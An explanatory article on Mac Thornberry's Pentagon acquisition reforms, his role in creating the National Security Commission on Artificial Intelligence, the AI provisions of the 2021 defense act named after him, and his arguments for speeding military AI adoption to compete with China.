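# Mac Thornberry on military AI, Pentagon reform and competition with China

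## Thornberry's career and his Pentagon purchasing laws, 2015–2019

William "Mac" Thornberry (born 1958) is a Republican politician who represented the Texas Panhandle in the US House of Representatives from January 1995 to January 2021. From 2015 to 2019 he chaired the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) and drafts the House version of the yearly defense policy law. As chairman, he worked mainly to change acquisition, the process by which the Pentagon decides what it needs, pays for its development and buys it. Thornberry argued that the United States was good at inventing military technology but slow to get it to its troops, and he later said the same about artificial intelligence.

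Before he ran for office, Thornberry worked for two Texas Republicans in Congress and served in Ronald Reagan's State Department as deputy assistant secretary for legislative affairs. He won his House seat in 1994, beating the Democratic incumbent, Bill Sarpalius, with 55 percent of the vote. He served for a time on the intelligence committee. In 2011 Speaker John Boehner picked him to lead a cybersecurity task force with members from nine committees. The House passed a package of cybersecurity bills the next year, but the Senate did not act on them.

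In 2009 Thornberry lost a contest for the leadership of the House Armed Services Committee to Buck McKeon of California, who had more seniority. Thornberry then served as McKeon's vice chairman. At a June 2014 hearing, McKeon said he had asked Thornberry to lead a long-term effort to cut the Pentagon's overhead and simplify its rules (House Armed Services Committee, 2014). Thornberry took over as chairman in January 2015. When the Democrats gained the majority in January 2019, he became ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, and held that post until he left Congress two years later.

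### How the Pentagon buys a weapon

A weapon starts as a requirement, a document in which one of the services, such as the Navy, states what the new system must do. Senior officials validate the document. The service must then fit the project into its multi-year budget plan, which feeds into the president's budget request to Congress. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defense policy and authorizes the program, and a separate appropriations act provides the money. After that the Pentagon can hire a contractor. A large program has to pass three formal reviews: Milestone A before it develops the technology, Milestone B before it develops the whole system, and Milestone C before production. Testers try the system under realistic conditions, and it reaches "initial operational capability" once some units have received it and can run and maintain it.

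Thornberry opened a January 2016 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform* (2016), by saying that requirements, budgeting and contracting could each take two years or more before a major program began, and that the program itself then took eight or nine years on average. Sean Stackley, who ran purchasing for the Navy, told the committee that a new threat appearing that week would already be too late for the 2017 budget and might or might not make the one for 2018.

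Software fits this sequence especially badly. Programmers normally release a rough version, see how users respond and revise it, whereas a Pentagon program fixes its requirements years before anyone uses the product. A recent example is the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX), the ground control software for GPS satellites. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the program was not taking in user feedback and that a list of unresolved problems was growing. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Air Force had spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX when its purchasing chief recommended in late 2025 that the Pentagon cancel it. The decision was still pending in March 2026.

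Thornberry put much of the blame on Congress. In a speech he gave while still vice chairman, he said that lawmakers had for decades passed one reform law after another to prevent fraud and abuse, which made the system slower and more expensive. The Lexington Institute's *Rep. Thornberry Takes Right Approach to Acquisition Reform* summarized the speech with approval.

### The reforms in the defense acts for 2016 to 2019

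Each defense act is named for the fiscal year it covers, so the 2016 act dates from late 2015. The House and Senate armed services committees write separate bills and then negotiate a single text. This makes it harder to credit the resulting laws to Thornberry alone, because John McCain, the Arizona Republican who chaired the Senate committee, had his own plans. The Congressional Research Service's *Acquisition Reform in House- and Senate-Passed Versions* (2015) compared the first pair of bills. It described the House bill as the first step in a multi-year effort, with many requests for reports, and the Senate bill as more sweeping and immediate.

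Thornberry would publish a draft, collect comments and then add the result to the NDAA. The committee's *Defense Reform* page has the first two drafts, a March 2015 bill that he introduced with the senior Democrat, Adam Smith, and a March 2016 bill of his own. A third followed in May 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *Acquisition Reform in the FY2016-FY2018 National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs)* (2018) counted 247 purchasing provisions from the House and Senate across the three acts, or about 82 a year, compared with 47 a year over the previous decade.

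The "middle tier" route is the change with the most money behind it today. Without it, a promising system that was too big for an emergency purchase had to go through the full process for major programs. In section 804 of the 2016 act, reprinted in MITRE's *Middle Tier Acquisition NDAA Language*, Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to write guidance for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding programs that would finish in two to five years. A year later, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, Congress took these programs out of the legal definition of a major defense acquisition program, the category with the heaviest oversight. The idea came from McCain's committee, and the Congressional Research Service found no counterpart in the House bill.

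The expert panel on purchasing rules has the same origin. Nobody had gone through the accumulated regulations for a generation, and in section 809 of the 2016 act Congress set up an independent panel to do so. Wifcon, a website on federal contracting, reprints the negotiators' note on the section, according to which the House bill had nothing similar and the House gave way. The Section 809 Panel had 16 members, worked until July 2019 and made 98 recommendations. Many of these were housekeeping: the second volume of the Section 809 Panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018) listed 100 statutory notes and three sections of the military code that Congress could repeal. The same volume cites the draft reform bill that Thornberry's committee circulated for the 2019 act, his last as chairman. (Congress also used the 2019 act to create the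 national commission on AI on which the next section turns.)

Other transaction agreements are deals between the Pentagon and private organizations, used mainly for research and prototypes. Certain purchasing statutes and regulations do not apply to them because they are not legally contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. They were already legal, but Congress widened their use for prototypes in section 815 of the 2016 act, made some of the authority permanent, and added eight more sections on the subject in the 2018 act. The problem was that many technology companies would not do business with the Pentagon. Stackley told the January 2016 hearing that they feared the paperwork, the layers of oversight and the loss of rights to their own data. At the same hearing, Richard Lombardi of the Air Force described a trial on an intelligence network in which 19 companies took part through such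 an agreement. Both winning teams included newcomers to defense work, and they offered their products at about 80 percent of the government's original cost estimate. Both chambers deserve credit for the 2018 provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Select Acquisition Reform Provisions in the House and Senate Versions* (2017) shows that both bills extended the authority for prototypes, but only the Senate's required training in its use and set a preference for it in science and technology projects.

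Modular open design is the reform most clearly Thornberry's. A ship or an aircraft lasts for decades, but its electronics go out of date in a few years, and adding a better sensor could require a whole new program. In Brookings' *Representative Mac Thornberry Discusses Defense Acquisition Reform Proposals* (2016), the transcript of a public conversation, he recalled an F-35 pilot who had described the fighter to him as "a big flying computer". He introduced H.R. 4741 (2016) the same day. The bill would require the Pentagon to design major weapons as a platform with separate components and open interfaces between them, so that a company could compete to build a better component without building the ship. Blakeley (2016), in the trade outlet Breaking Defense, called the approach "plug-and-play" and noted that the bill covered programs begun after October 1, 2018.

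Thornberry told Brookings he hoped the modular design requirement would lead more small and medium-sized companies to bid. He also hoped losing bidders would file fewer legal protests, since they would not have to wait ten or twenty years for another chance. On intellectual property, he proposed that the interface be open to everyone, but that a company that paid for the technology inside a component keep the rights to it. The requirement became law in section 805 of the 2017 act, under the heading *Modular Open System Approach in Development of Major Weapon Systems*. The Congressional Research Service's *Acquisition Reform in the House and Senate Versions* (2016) lists a related section in the Senate bill, so McCain's committee was not opposed. Thornberry's package also included cost and schedule targets for each major program and a scorecard for Congress after each milestone. Frank Kendall,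 the Pentagon's purchasing chief, was already setting such targets, and Thornberry wanted the practice to continue after Kendall left.

The most disputed change was the breakup of Kendall's office. Congress had created a single under secretary for acquisition in 1986, after a presidential commission found that nobody in the defense secretary's office supervised purchasing full-time and that the services were acting independently. By 2016 the Senate committee thought the arrangement was holding back technology. It pointed to the 1960s and 1970s, when a separate head of research had promoted the work that led to stealth aircraft and precision weapons. Section 901 of the 2017 act, also a Senate proposal, replaced the office with two, one for research and engineering and one for acquisition and sustainment.

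Thornberry's own concern was who answered for each program. When something went wrong, he said at Brookings, the services, the secretary's staff and the testers all blamed one another. He compared the Pentagon to a corporation, in which headquarters controls the budget, the divisions build the products and a division manager who fails loses the job. The 2016 act had already made the services' own purchasing executives the usual decision-makers at the milestones. That change, too, began in the Senate; the House bill of 2015 had asked only for reports on the service chiefs' role.

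A smaller change, which originated in the House, was to let federal agencies buy through online marketplaces. Thornberry said in 2017 that for office supplies, "you ought to be able to go on Amazon and do it". Section 846 of the 2018 act required the General Services Administration, which buys common goods for the federal government, to contract with several commercial marketplaces for agencies to use. The Congressional Research Service noted that some observers doubted this would increase competition or lower prices.

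### The dispute over speed and risk

The Obama administration objected strongly to parts of this program, mostly those from the Senate. It complained that under the 2016 act, a weaker under secretary could not protect the defense secretary from "unwarranted optimism" in the services' plans. A year later it argued that the proposed research chief would not be responsible for developmental testing, which catches design faults early, and could not direct the services, making it harder for the defense secretary to guide them on major programs. It predicted a return to cost estimates that were too low, thin testing and reliance on immature technology, just when, by its account, the figures were improving. Some of these objections applied more to the Senate's draft than to the final law, which kept a separate under secretary for acquisition.

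Two provisions from Thornberry's chamber, the House, were open to the same criticism. The House bill for 2016 took away the power of the Pentagon's head of developmental testing to approve test plans, leaving the official an advisory role. The House bill for 2018 raised the contract value above which contractors had to provide certified cost data from $500,000 to $2.5 million, while the Senate proposed $1 million. The Congressional Research Service observed that a higher threshold spares companies some paperwork but leaves the government with less evidence on whether a price is fair. The final act raised the threshold. The Senate committee was concerned enough about prices that year to ask GAO to examine whether some suppliers were overcharging for spare parts by presenting them as commercial goods.

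On risk, Thornberry argued that programs still failed under the old system, only later and at greater expense. At the January 2016 hearing, Smith said that every scandal over a failed program brought more oversight, which added people and slowed the process, and that Congress would have to let program managers make mistakes. Thornberry agreed that "we have got to allow people to make mistakes" and said that building a prototype and seeing whether it worked before buying a lot of them would make this affordable. At Brookings two months later, he said that if every prototype succeeds, "you're not really pushing very hard", and that members of Congress would have to stop berating officials for failed experiments.

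This reply addresses testing better than it may seem to, because a prototype is itself an early test. To control prices, he relied on competition between component makers and on fixed-price contracts, which companies can accept more easily when the technology is well understood. But both answers depend on his own condition that experiments run separately from formal programs, with small funds of their own, and that a program begin only when the technology is mature. If programs start on the fast route with unproven technology, the Pentagon gets the lighter oversight without the early failures that were supposed to justify it. When officials first took up the middle tier, the trade outlet Inside Defense noted that costly failures could test the patience of Congress.

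### What GAO has measured

GAO has found no improvement in the overall speed of purchasing. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) put the expected time from the start of a major program to its first usable capability at almost 12 years, 18 months longer than the year before. The figure in the 2026 edition was just over 12 years, excluding six programs that had no delivery date. Thornberry's 2016 figure of eight or nine years may not have been counted from exactly the same starting point, so the difference is not a reliable measure of a slowdown.

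The reforms also can't fairly be blamed for the whole average. The 43 programs in the 2026 assessment that had already delivered took about 11 years, so a typical one began before the 2016 act could affect it. But the 17 with future delivery dates are scheduled to take an average of 149 months, or more than 12 years, and GAO thinks further delays are likely.

The middle tier is a cleaner test of the reforms because it did not exist before them. In 2026, 23 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs were on this route, at a planned cost of at least $49 billion. But many programs have entered it with immature technology. GAO rates technology on a readiness scale and generally counts level 7 as mature, which means roughly that a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the middle tier below that level, some of them at level 3 or 4. In 2025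 GAO looked at seven such programs that had left the route and found that none was ready for production or fielding.

Individual programs show the same pattern. The Air Force's F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. The B-52 bomber's engine replacement program also began on the middle tier, but moved to the ordinary process and now expects its first capability 14 years after it started. The Army did not identify the critical technologies in its XM30 infantry vehicle until seven years after putting the program on the middle tier, and several turned out to be immature. GAO cites "growing evidence" that the middle tier is not delivering usable weapons faster.

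The administration's warning about immature technology has held up fairly well, although it was about breaking up the purchasing office, not about the middle tier. The evidence is less damaging to Thornberry's theory, because these programs broke his rule. But it counts against the idea that Congress could create a fast route and leave the entry conditions to the Pentagon. GAO blames the Pentagon's policy. Under that policy, the route is not meant mainly for technology development, but there is no minimum level of maturity.

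Modular design has spread further, at least by the programs' own accounts. In a summary, Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee credited Thornberry with more than sixty enacted proposals but listed modular design among those on which the Pentagon had not made enough progress. They said he would propose withholding some of the Pentagon's money until it made more. By 2026 most of the 48 programs that GAO questioned said they used a modular open approach or planned to. But only 16 of them were building or planning what GAO calls a minimum viable product, a first version that troops can use while engineers improve it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had described a similar aim as central to Thornberry's 2016 bill, under which the Pentagon would field a minimum acceptable capability and improve it with better components.

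### The purchasing changes of 2025 and 2026

A new round of purchasing reform began with an executive order in April 2025. A Pentagon strategy followed in November, and Congress devoted a whole title of the 2026 defense act to the subject. Most of these changes build on the laws of Thornberry's years. The strategy calls for modular open designs wherever practicable, and the 2026 act puts more weight on commercial products and services. The two offices created by the 2017 breakup still exist, and the one for acquisition and sustainment issued the strategy. In March 2025, the defense secretary had already given preference to a separate purchasing route for software, designed for frequent releases.

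The cost targets and scorecards of the 2017 act apply to one program at a time, as does nearly everything else in Pentagon purchasing. The biggest departure in the 2025 strategy is that officials are to manage portfolios of related systems, so that they can judge how well a group of weapons works together. GAO expects to change its yearly assessment to match.

The strategy keeps the middle tier but supervises it more closely, adding plans for maturing technology as a check on programs that use it. It also says the Pentagon may create or amend a route for combinations of systems, which the middle tier was not designed to handle. GAO recommended a firmer rule, and the Pentagon agreed, that programs should either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. Thornberry asked for a very similar separation of experiments from programs at Brookings in 2016.

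## The AI commission and the 2021 defense act named after him

The last defense act of Thornberry's chairmanship, for fiscal year 2019, set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the AI commission), a temporary body of 15 members to study the technology and advise the president and Congress (section 1051). The idea came from Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who led the subcommittee on emerging threats of Thornberry's committee. Thornberry helped pass the provision and appointed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who became the commission's chair.

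### How Congress created the commission

Stefanik introduced a separate bill on March 20, 2018. It had eight cosponsors, five Republicans and three Democrats, according to ProPublica's *H.R.5356* (2018). She told FedScoop that the United States had to become the global leader in AI for its security and economy. Her bill provided for an 11-member commission, according to The Next Web's *Proposed GOP bill seeks to educate Trump on AI* (2018). Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto followed with a version that had 15 members, the number in the final law.

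On May 24, 2018, Stefanik offered the commission as an amendment to the defense bill, which Thornberry was managing on the floor; the House never voted on her standalone bill. Thornberry had grouped amendments into packages so that the House could adopt many at once, and the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2018) lists hers among the 23 in his seventh package. The House adopted the package by voice vote and passed the defense bill that day, 351 to 66. Thornberry then served on the conference that settled the final text with the Senate, and President Trump signed the act on August 13. Thornberry's committee did not originate the commission, though he could probably have kept it out of the bill.

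In 2021, Thornberry gave two reasons for creating the commission: AI was developing faster than law and policy, and China was investing heavily in it. The most relevant hearing of the time took place on April 17, 2018, between Stefanik's bill and the floor vote. The transcript is the House Armed Services Committee's *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019). One witness was Schmidt, who by then chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outsiders that advises the defense secretary on technology. The other was Michael Griffin, who held the new research post that Congress had created by breaking up Frank Kendall's office. In his opening statement, Thornberry talked about purchasing reform and the complacency of militaries used to winning. He warned that rivals were catching up in technology, but he did not mention AI.

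The witnesses and other members did most of the talking about AI. Schmidt told the committee that China had publicly set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and he urged the Pentagon to open an AI center. Griffin had heard that the Pentagon had 592 separate AI projects, a number he could not verify, and said they needed more focus. Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat, pointed out that the government had controlled the development of the atomic bomb, whereas private companies were leading in AI. Stefanik asked how to win over technology workers who objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage and had Google as a contractor. Schmidt said his two roles had kept him away from the details of Maven, but he expected the industry to agree on principles for the use of AI.

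Thornberry's questions were about purchasing. He asked why small companies found it so hard to get into defense work and whether the technology industry was reluctant to deal with the Pentagon. Griffin complained that he could not spend money on a new problem unless Congress had already approved funds for it. Thornberry wondered how to write a trial that would give the Pentagon more flexibility, and Schmidt suggested a small fund whose spending Congress would review about every six months.

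The hearing suggests that Thornberry came to AI through his work on purchasing, and that Stefanik and Schmidt were ahead of him in treating it as a contest with China. But a single hearing, followed by a classified session, isn't enough to establish what he thought about AI in 2018.

### The mandate and the members

Congress wanted the commission's advice on American competitiveness, foreign progress, the workforce, shared standards for data, the ethics of AI and the risks of using it in war. The law included five definitions of AI, the first of which covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) questioned whether the commission's budget and schedule were adequate. The first report was due in February 2019, only three months after the deadline for appointing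 the members, but the commission did not hold its first full meeting until March. Congress later extended its life so that it could deliver a final report in March 2021.

The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees filled 12 of the commission's 15 seats. The defense secretary filled two more and the commerce secretary one. The commission (NSCAI) published a list of who had nominated each member, and Inside Defense described the members' jobs at the time.

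| Member | Position when appointed | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | Adviser to Alphabet, former Google chief executive | Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
| Eric Horvitz | Director of Microsoft Research Labs | Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
| Katharina McFarland | Former Pentagon acquisition official | Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
| Robert Work | Former deputy defense secretary | Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
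| Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle | Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
| Steve Chien | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
| Jason Matheny | Former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm | Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
| Chris Darby | Head of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund | Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive of Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
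| Mignon Clyburn | Former telecommunications regulator | Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President of Dakota State University | John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
| Ken Ford | Head of a Florida research institute | Bill Nelson (D), Senate Commerce |
| William Mark | SRI International, a research institute | James Mattis, defense secretary |
| Andrew Moore | Head of AI at Google Cloud | James Mattis, defense secretary |
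| Gilman Louie | Venture capitalist, founder of In-Q-Tel | Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary |

Thornberry and Smith announced their choices together on November 14, 2018. Thornberry appointed Schmidt to the commission. Under the law, the members elected their own leaders, and they chose Schmidt as chair and Work as vice chair.

### What the commission concluded

The commission approved its final report on March 1, 2021, two months after Thornberry left Congress. The main finding of the report, which was more than 700 pages long, was that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commission wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, a target that Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress* focused on. In much of the report's defense half, the commission argued that the private sector had the technology and the Pentagon was slow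 to adopt it, points that would have been familiar from Thornberry's hearings.

The commission's remedies went well beyond the Pentagon. It proposed doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and having the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research. It asked for subsidies to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States and for an academy to train technical staff for the government. It also found that no single White House office was responsible for technology competition. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Begins Deliberating Final Report, Keeps Recommendation For White House Leadership* reported that the commission proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president, to fill that gap.

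The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that they could comply with the laws of war if engineers designed and tested them properly and a human commander or operator authorized their use. It also doubted that a ban would work, because governments did not agree on what counted as an autonomous weapon, had no reliable way to inspect one another's software, and could not trust Russia or China to keep their commitments.

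The effect of the commission's condition depends on what "authorized" means. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A commander could therefore meet the condition by approving the launch of a weapon that then chose its own target. Work told a public meeting in January 2021 that there was a "moral imperative" to at least explore the idea of autonomous weapons, since they might make fewer mistakes than people. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against such weapons, replied that the commission's focus on competing with Russia and China would encourage an arms race.

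The commission was firmer about nuclear weapons. It asked the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorize their use, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Such a pledge is no easier to verify than a ban on autonomous weapons, so the commission was holding the two ideas to different standards. Unlike a ban, the pledge would have required no change in American policy. President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

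Thornberry was not a member of the commission that took these positions, so his view of autonomous weapons has to come from his own writing.

### Industry members and closed meetings

Critics objected that so many commissioners came from companies that stood to gain from the commission's advice. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all had senior people on a body that was going to recommend more federal spending on AI and computing. Google had the most ties, since Schmidt advised its parent company, Moore ran AI for its cloud business and Louie sat on one of its advisory boards. Inside Defense pointed out that Amazon and Oracle were fighting in court over a huge Pentagon cloud computing program when Jassy and Catz received their seats.

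Schmidt's private investments added to the criticism. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and organizations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair, but it found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules. The argument for having such members was that few people outside the large companies had built advanced AI systems, which was close to Larsen's point at the 2018 hearing. That is a better reason to hear from company executives than to let them vote on the recommendations.

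The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, sued the commission in September 2019 for access to its records and its closed meetings. The commission argued that it was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government documents. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that it was, because Congress had made it an independent establishment within the executive branch.

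The government then used this ruling to argue that the commission, as an agency, could not also be an advisory committee and was therefore exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings. McFadden rejected that argument too in June 2020 and held that both laws applied.

EPIC had won on both points, and the commission opened its full meetings to the public from July 2020. By then it had written an interim report and a first set of recommendations behind closed doors, but it debated and approved the final report in public. Schmidt was familiar with the requirement, having told Thornberry's committee at the 2018 hearing that the Defense Innovation Board was an advisory committee under the same law and had to hold public hearings.

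### The 2021 defense act and its authors

The commission sent Congress recommendations before its final report. It sent one set in the spring of 2020. In July it approved 35 more, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations To White House, Congress*. Congress put several of the recommendations into the defense act for fiscal year 2021.

That act is the William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act, Public Law 116-283. Congress sometimes names a defense act after a departing leader of one of the armed services committees, as it had done for McKeon, and Thornberry was about to retire. Adam Smith, by then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, sponsored the bill. As ranking member, Thornberry helped negotiate it and supported it, but he did not control its contents.

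Other members wrote most of the AI provisions. Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Stefanik led the subcommittee responsible for military technology. Defense Daily's *HASC Adds NDAA Amendments Based On Recommendations From AI, Cyber Commissions* reported that the House committee added several of the AI commission's proposals before approving the bill unanimously. The civilian part came mainly from a bill by the leaders of the House Science Committee, Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, and Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican. Senators Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman had a similar bill in the Senate. (Heinrich had nearly joined the AI commission himself. Warner appointed him first, and chose Darby after the Senate Ethics Committee advised that a sitting senator could not serve.)

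President Trump vetoed the act on December 23, 2020, for reasons unrelated to AI. He objected that it did not repeal Section 230, the law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, and that it required the Pentagon to rename bases that honored Confederate officers. Thornberry urged the House to override the veto and voted to do so. The House overrode it by 322 votes to 87 on December 28, and the Senate followed on January 1, 2021, by 81 to 13. The override, the only one of Trump's first term, came two days before Thornberry's last term ended.

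### The AI provisions

The civilian provisions make up division E of the act, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which begins at section 5001. The U.S. Code (2020) includes most of the division as a separate chapter. The division created a program to coordinate AI research across the government, with an office in the White House, an advisory committee and a network of research institutes.

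Section 5301 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) two years to write a framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST published the voluntary framework in January 2023. It sets out steps an organization can take to identify, measure and reduce the risks of an AI system, such as unreliable results and breaches of privacy.

Congress is still building on division E. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill on the security of AI systems. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* would amend the 2020 initiative act, which it cites as part of the Thornberry act.

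Among the military provisions, section 235 dealt with the ethics of AI that the Pentagon buys. The Pentagon had adopted a set of ethical principles for AI in February 2020, on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board under Schmidt. These principles are hard to apply to purchased software because the contractor chooses the training data and does much of the testing. Congress gave the defense secretary 180 days to assess whether the Pentagon had the expertise and resources to ensure that the AI it bought had been developed ethically and responsibly. The section also required a briefing to Congress, but it did not forbid the Pentagon to buy a system that fell short of that standard.

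### The Joint AI Center and its successor

The Pentagon opened its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, two months after Schmidt recommended such a center at Thornberry's hearing. Griffin had told the committee he believed it would come under his research office, but the Pentagon put it under the chief information officer, who is responsible for computer networks. The center was supposed to spread the use of AI across the services, but it was several levels below the defense secretary and relied on other offices to sign its contracts.

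The AI commission recommended in 2020 that the center's director report directly to the defense secretary. Congress largely followed this advice in Section 232 of the 2021 act, which put the center under the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking official. Section 808 let the director buy technology directly, with up to $75 million a year in new contracts through 2025. The amount was very small by Pentagon standards, but the authority addressed the problem Griffin had described in 2018, when he said neither he nor a four-star general could send money to a team that wanted to experiment with drones.

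In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center with its data office and a small team of software engineers to create the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The new office still reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon had it report instead to the under secretary for research and engineering, Griffin's former post. This undid the main organizational change the commission had asked for, although the office has broader responsibilities than the center did.

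The office's duties may grow again. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals for the 2027 defense act, includes one to make the office's chief responsible for addressing threats from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The 2026 act already requires a steering committee of top Pentagon leaders on advanced AI, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported. The 2021 act had authorized a committee on emerging technology more broadly, which was another of the commission's ideas.

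### The research resource

The commission's proposal for a national AI research resource has moved more slowly. Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than most universities can afford, so academic researchers were falling behind companies. In 2020 the commission recommended a pilot program to give them shared access to computers and data. A group of universities led by Stanford had been asking for the same thing.

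Section 5106 of the 2021 act set up a task force to plan the resource, but the act did not fund the resource itself. The task force, with members from government, universities and private organizations, reported in January 2023 and estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. A year later the National Science Foundation started a pilot, using computing time that federal agencies and companies had contributed.

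More than five years after the act, Congress was still working on a permanent version of the resource. The House Science Committee had a bill to establish one on its agenda in June 2026. *The Great American AI Act*, a draft by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, also has a section on the resource.

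## His 2021 case for military AI

Nine months after he left Congress, Thornberry gave his fullest account of his views on AI in an interview with Mark Valentine of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI and sells AI to the Pentagon. The company posted the transcript, *Building a Framework to Accelerate the Adoption of AI for National Security*, on October 6, 2021. Thornberry argued that China was putting new technology into its armed forces very quickly, and that the United States could keep up only if private companies chose to help.

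Scale had a commercial interest in this message. Valentine ran its federal business, and he wrote in a post for Scale AI that he had come across the company while working at Microsoft, through a Pentagon customer the two shared. He asked friendly questions and never challenged the argument. But Thornberry had already made part of it in an op-ed that summer and repeated much of it elsewhere until 2023, so he was not just tailoring it to his host.

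### Why he thought the United States could lose

Thornberry began with military history, saying that successful armed forces find it hard to change, while those that lose a war know they did something wrong and want to fix it before the next one. He had worried about this since he entered Congress. In episode 7 of *Building the Base*, a Business Executives for National Security podcast, released in about 2022, he recalled saying in a 1990s speech that nations that take advantage of technological change win and the others get left behind.

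In the interview he expressed the same idea by paraphrasing Basil Liddell Hart, a British military writer, as saying that there is always a gap between the development of a technology and its adoption by armed forces, and that what happens in that gap decides the fate of nations. On this view, being the first to organize an army around a weapon matters more than inventing it.

Thornberry's example was the Blitzkrieg. France and Britain also had tanks and aircraft in 1940, but Germany, which had lost the previous war, had learned to use them together and defeated France in six weeks. This fits his theory well, but Germany then lost the war to countries with far more factories and people, so the example supports a weaker claim than the one he made. Slow adoption can make a country lose a campaign, but whether it also loses the war depends on how much time and industry it has left.

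He then turned to China. According to Thornberry, the American success in the 1991 Gulf War shocked China's leaders, who decided they had to do things differently. Since then they had developed, fielded and stolen technology "at an incredible pace". China was also unlike any earlier adversary because it could compete economically as well as militarily. (China had not fought in the Gulf War, so a country can evidently reform after watching somebody else lose. That is encouraging for Thornberry, who wanted the United States to change without a defeat of its own.)

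He thought China's main advantage was political. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials talked about a "whole of government" approach, which in practice meant getting the Pentagon to talk to the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. China had a "whole of country" approach, he said, in which the state could direct private companies or take what it wanted from them. The Cipher Brief's 2026 *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* similarly says that China's centralized system lets it use civilian AI companies to modernize its armed forces. One of its examples is the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, whose technology is now part of the military's effort to modernize its health care. Health care is a fairly mild example, and it doesn't show whether DeepSeek had any choice.

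Thornberry said it was "too close to call right now" whether the United States would change fast enough to defend itself, though he did not estimate how far ahead or behind either country was. If it did not, he said, "we lose", and the next generation would inherit a more dangerous and less prosperous world. He tied this to trade, saying that American cotton, beef and medical supplies cross the oceans safely because the US Navy protects shipping. He ended the interview more hopefully, saying he worried less about what China could do to the United States than about what Americans would do to themselves.

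### Companies that do not need the government

The internet and GPS began as military projects and later spread to civilian life. AI has moved from civilian life to the military, which Thornberry called a fundamental change. He had seen an early version of the problem in 2003, when he chaired a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and concluded that the government could not protect computer networks without private companies.

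Software companies can sell to banks and hospitals, so they don't have to put up with the Pentagon the way a company that builds only submarines does. If contracts are too slow and the rules too burdensome, Thornberry said, they will "go about their own way", and the United States will lose the race with China. He returned to this in *The Pentagon must make a culture shift to embrace innovation*, a 2023 Defense News op-ed that does not mention AI by name. In it, he warned that the Pentagon would quickly lose partners if it stayed unwelcoming.

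Valentine asked why a young entrepreneur should bother with the Pentagon when there was more money elsewhere. Thornberry first appealed to patriotism, saying that founders owe something to the country that let them succeed. He added that a company with both government and commercial customers has more than one source of income. In the BENS podcast, he said that a business can't work for the government at a loss, and that companies needed to see others profit from defense work before they would try it themselves.

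Google employees' protest against Project Maven had made members of Congress suspect that the technology industry did not want to work on defense. Thornberry said in the podcast that this was changing, but that technology companies should say publicly that they had a responsibility to contribute.

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was a hard test of voluntary cooperation. Anthropic was already working with the Pentagon, but it would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It refused the Pentagon's demand to lift these limits. Fox News reported that President Trump planned to order a federal ban on the company's AI.

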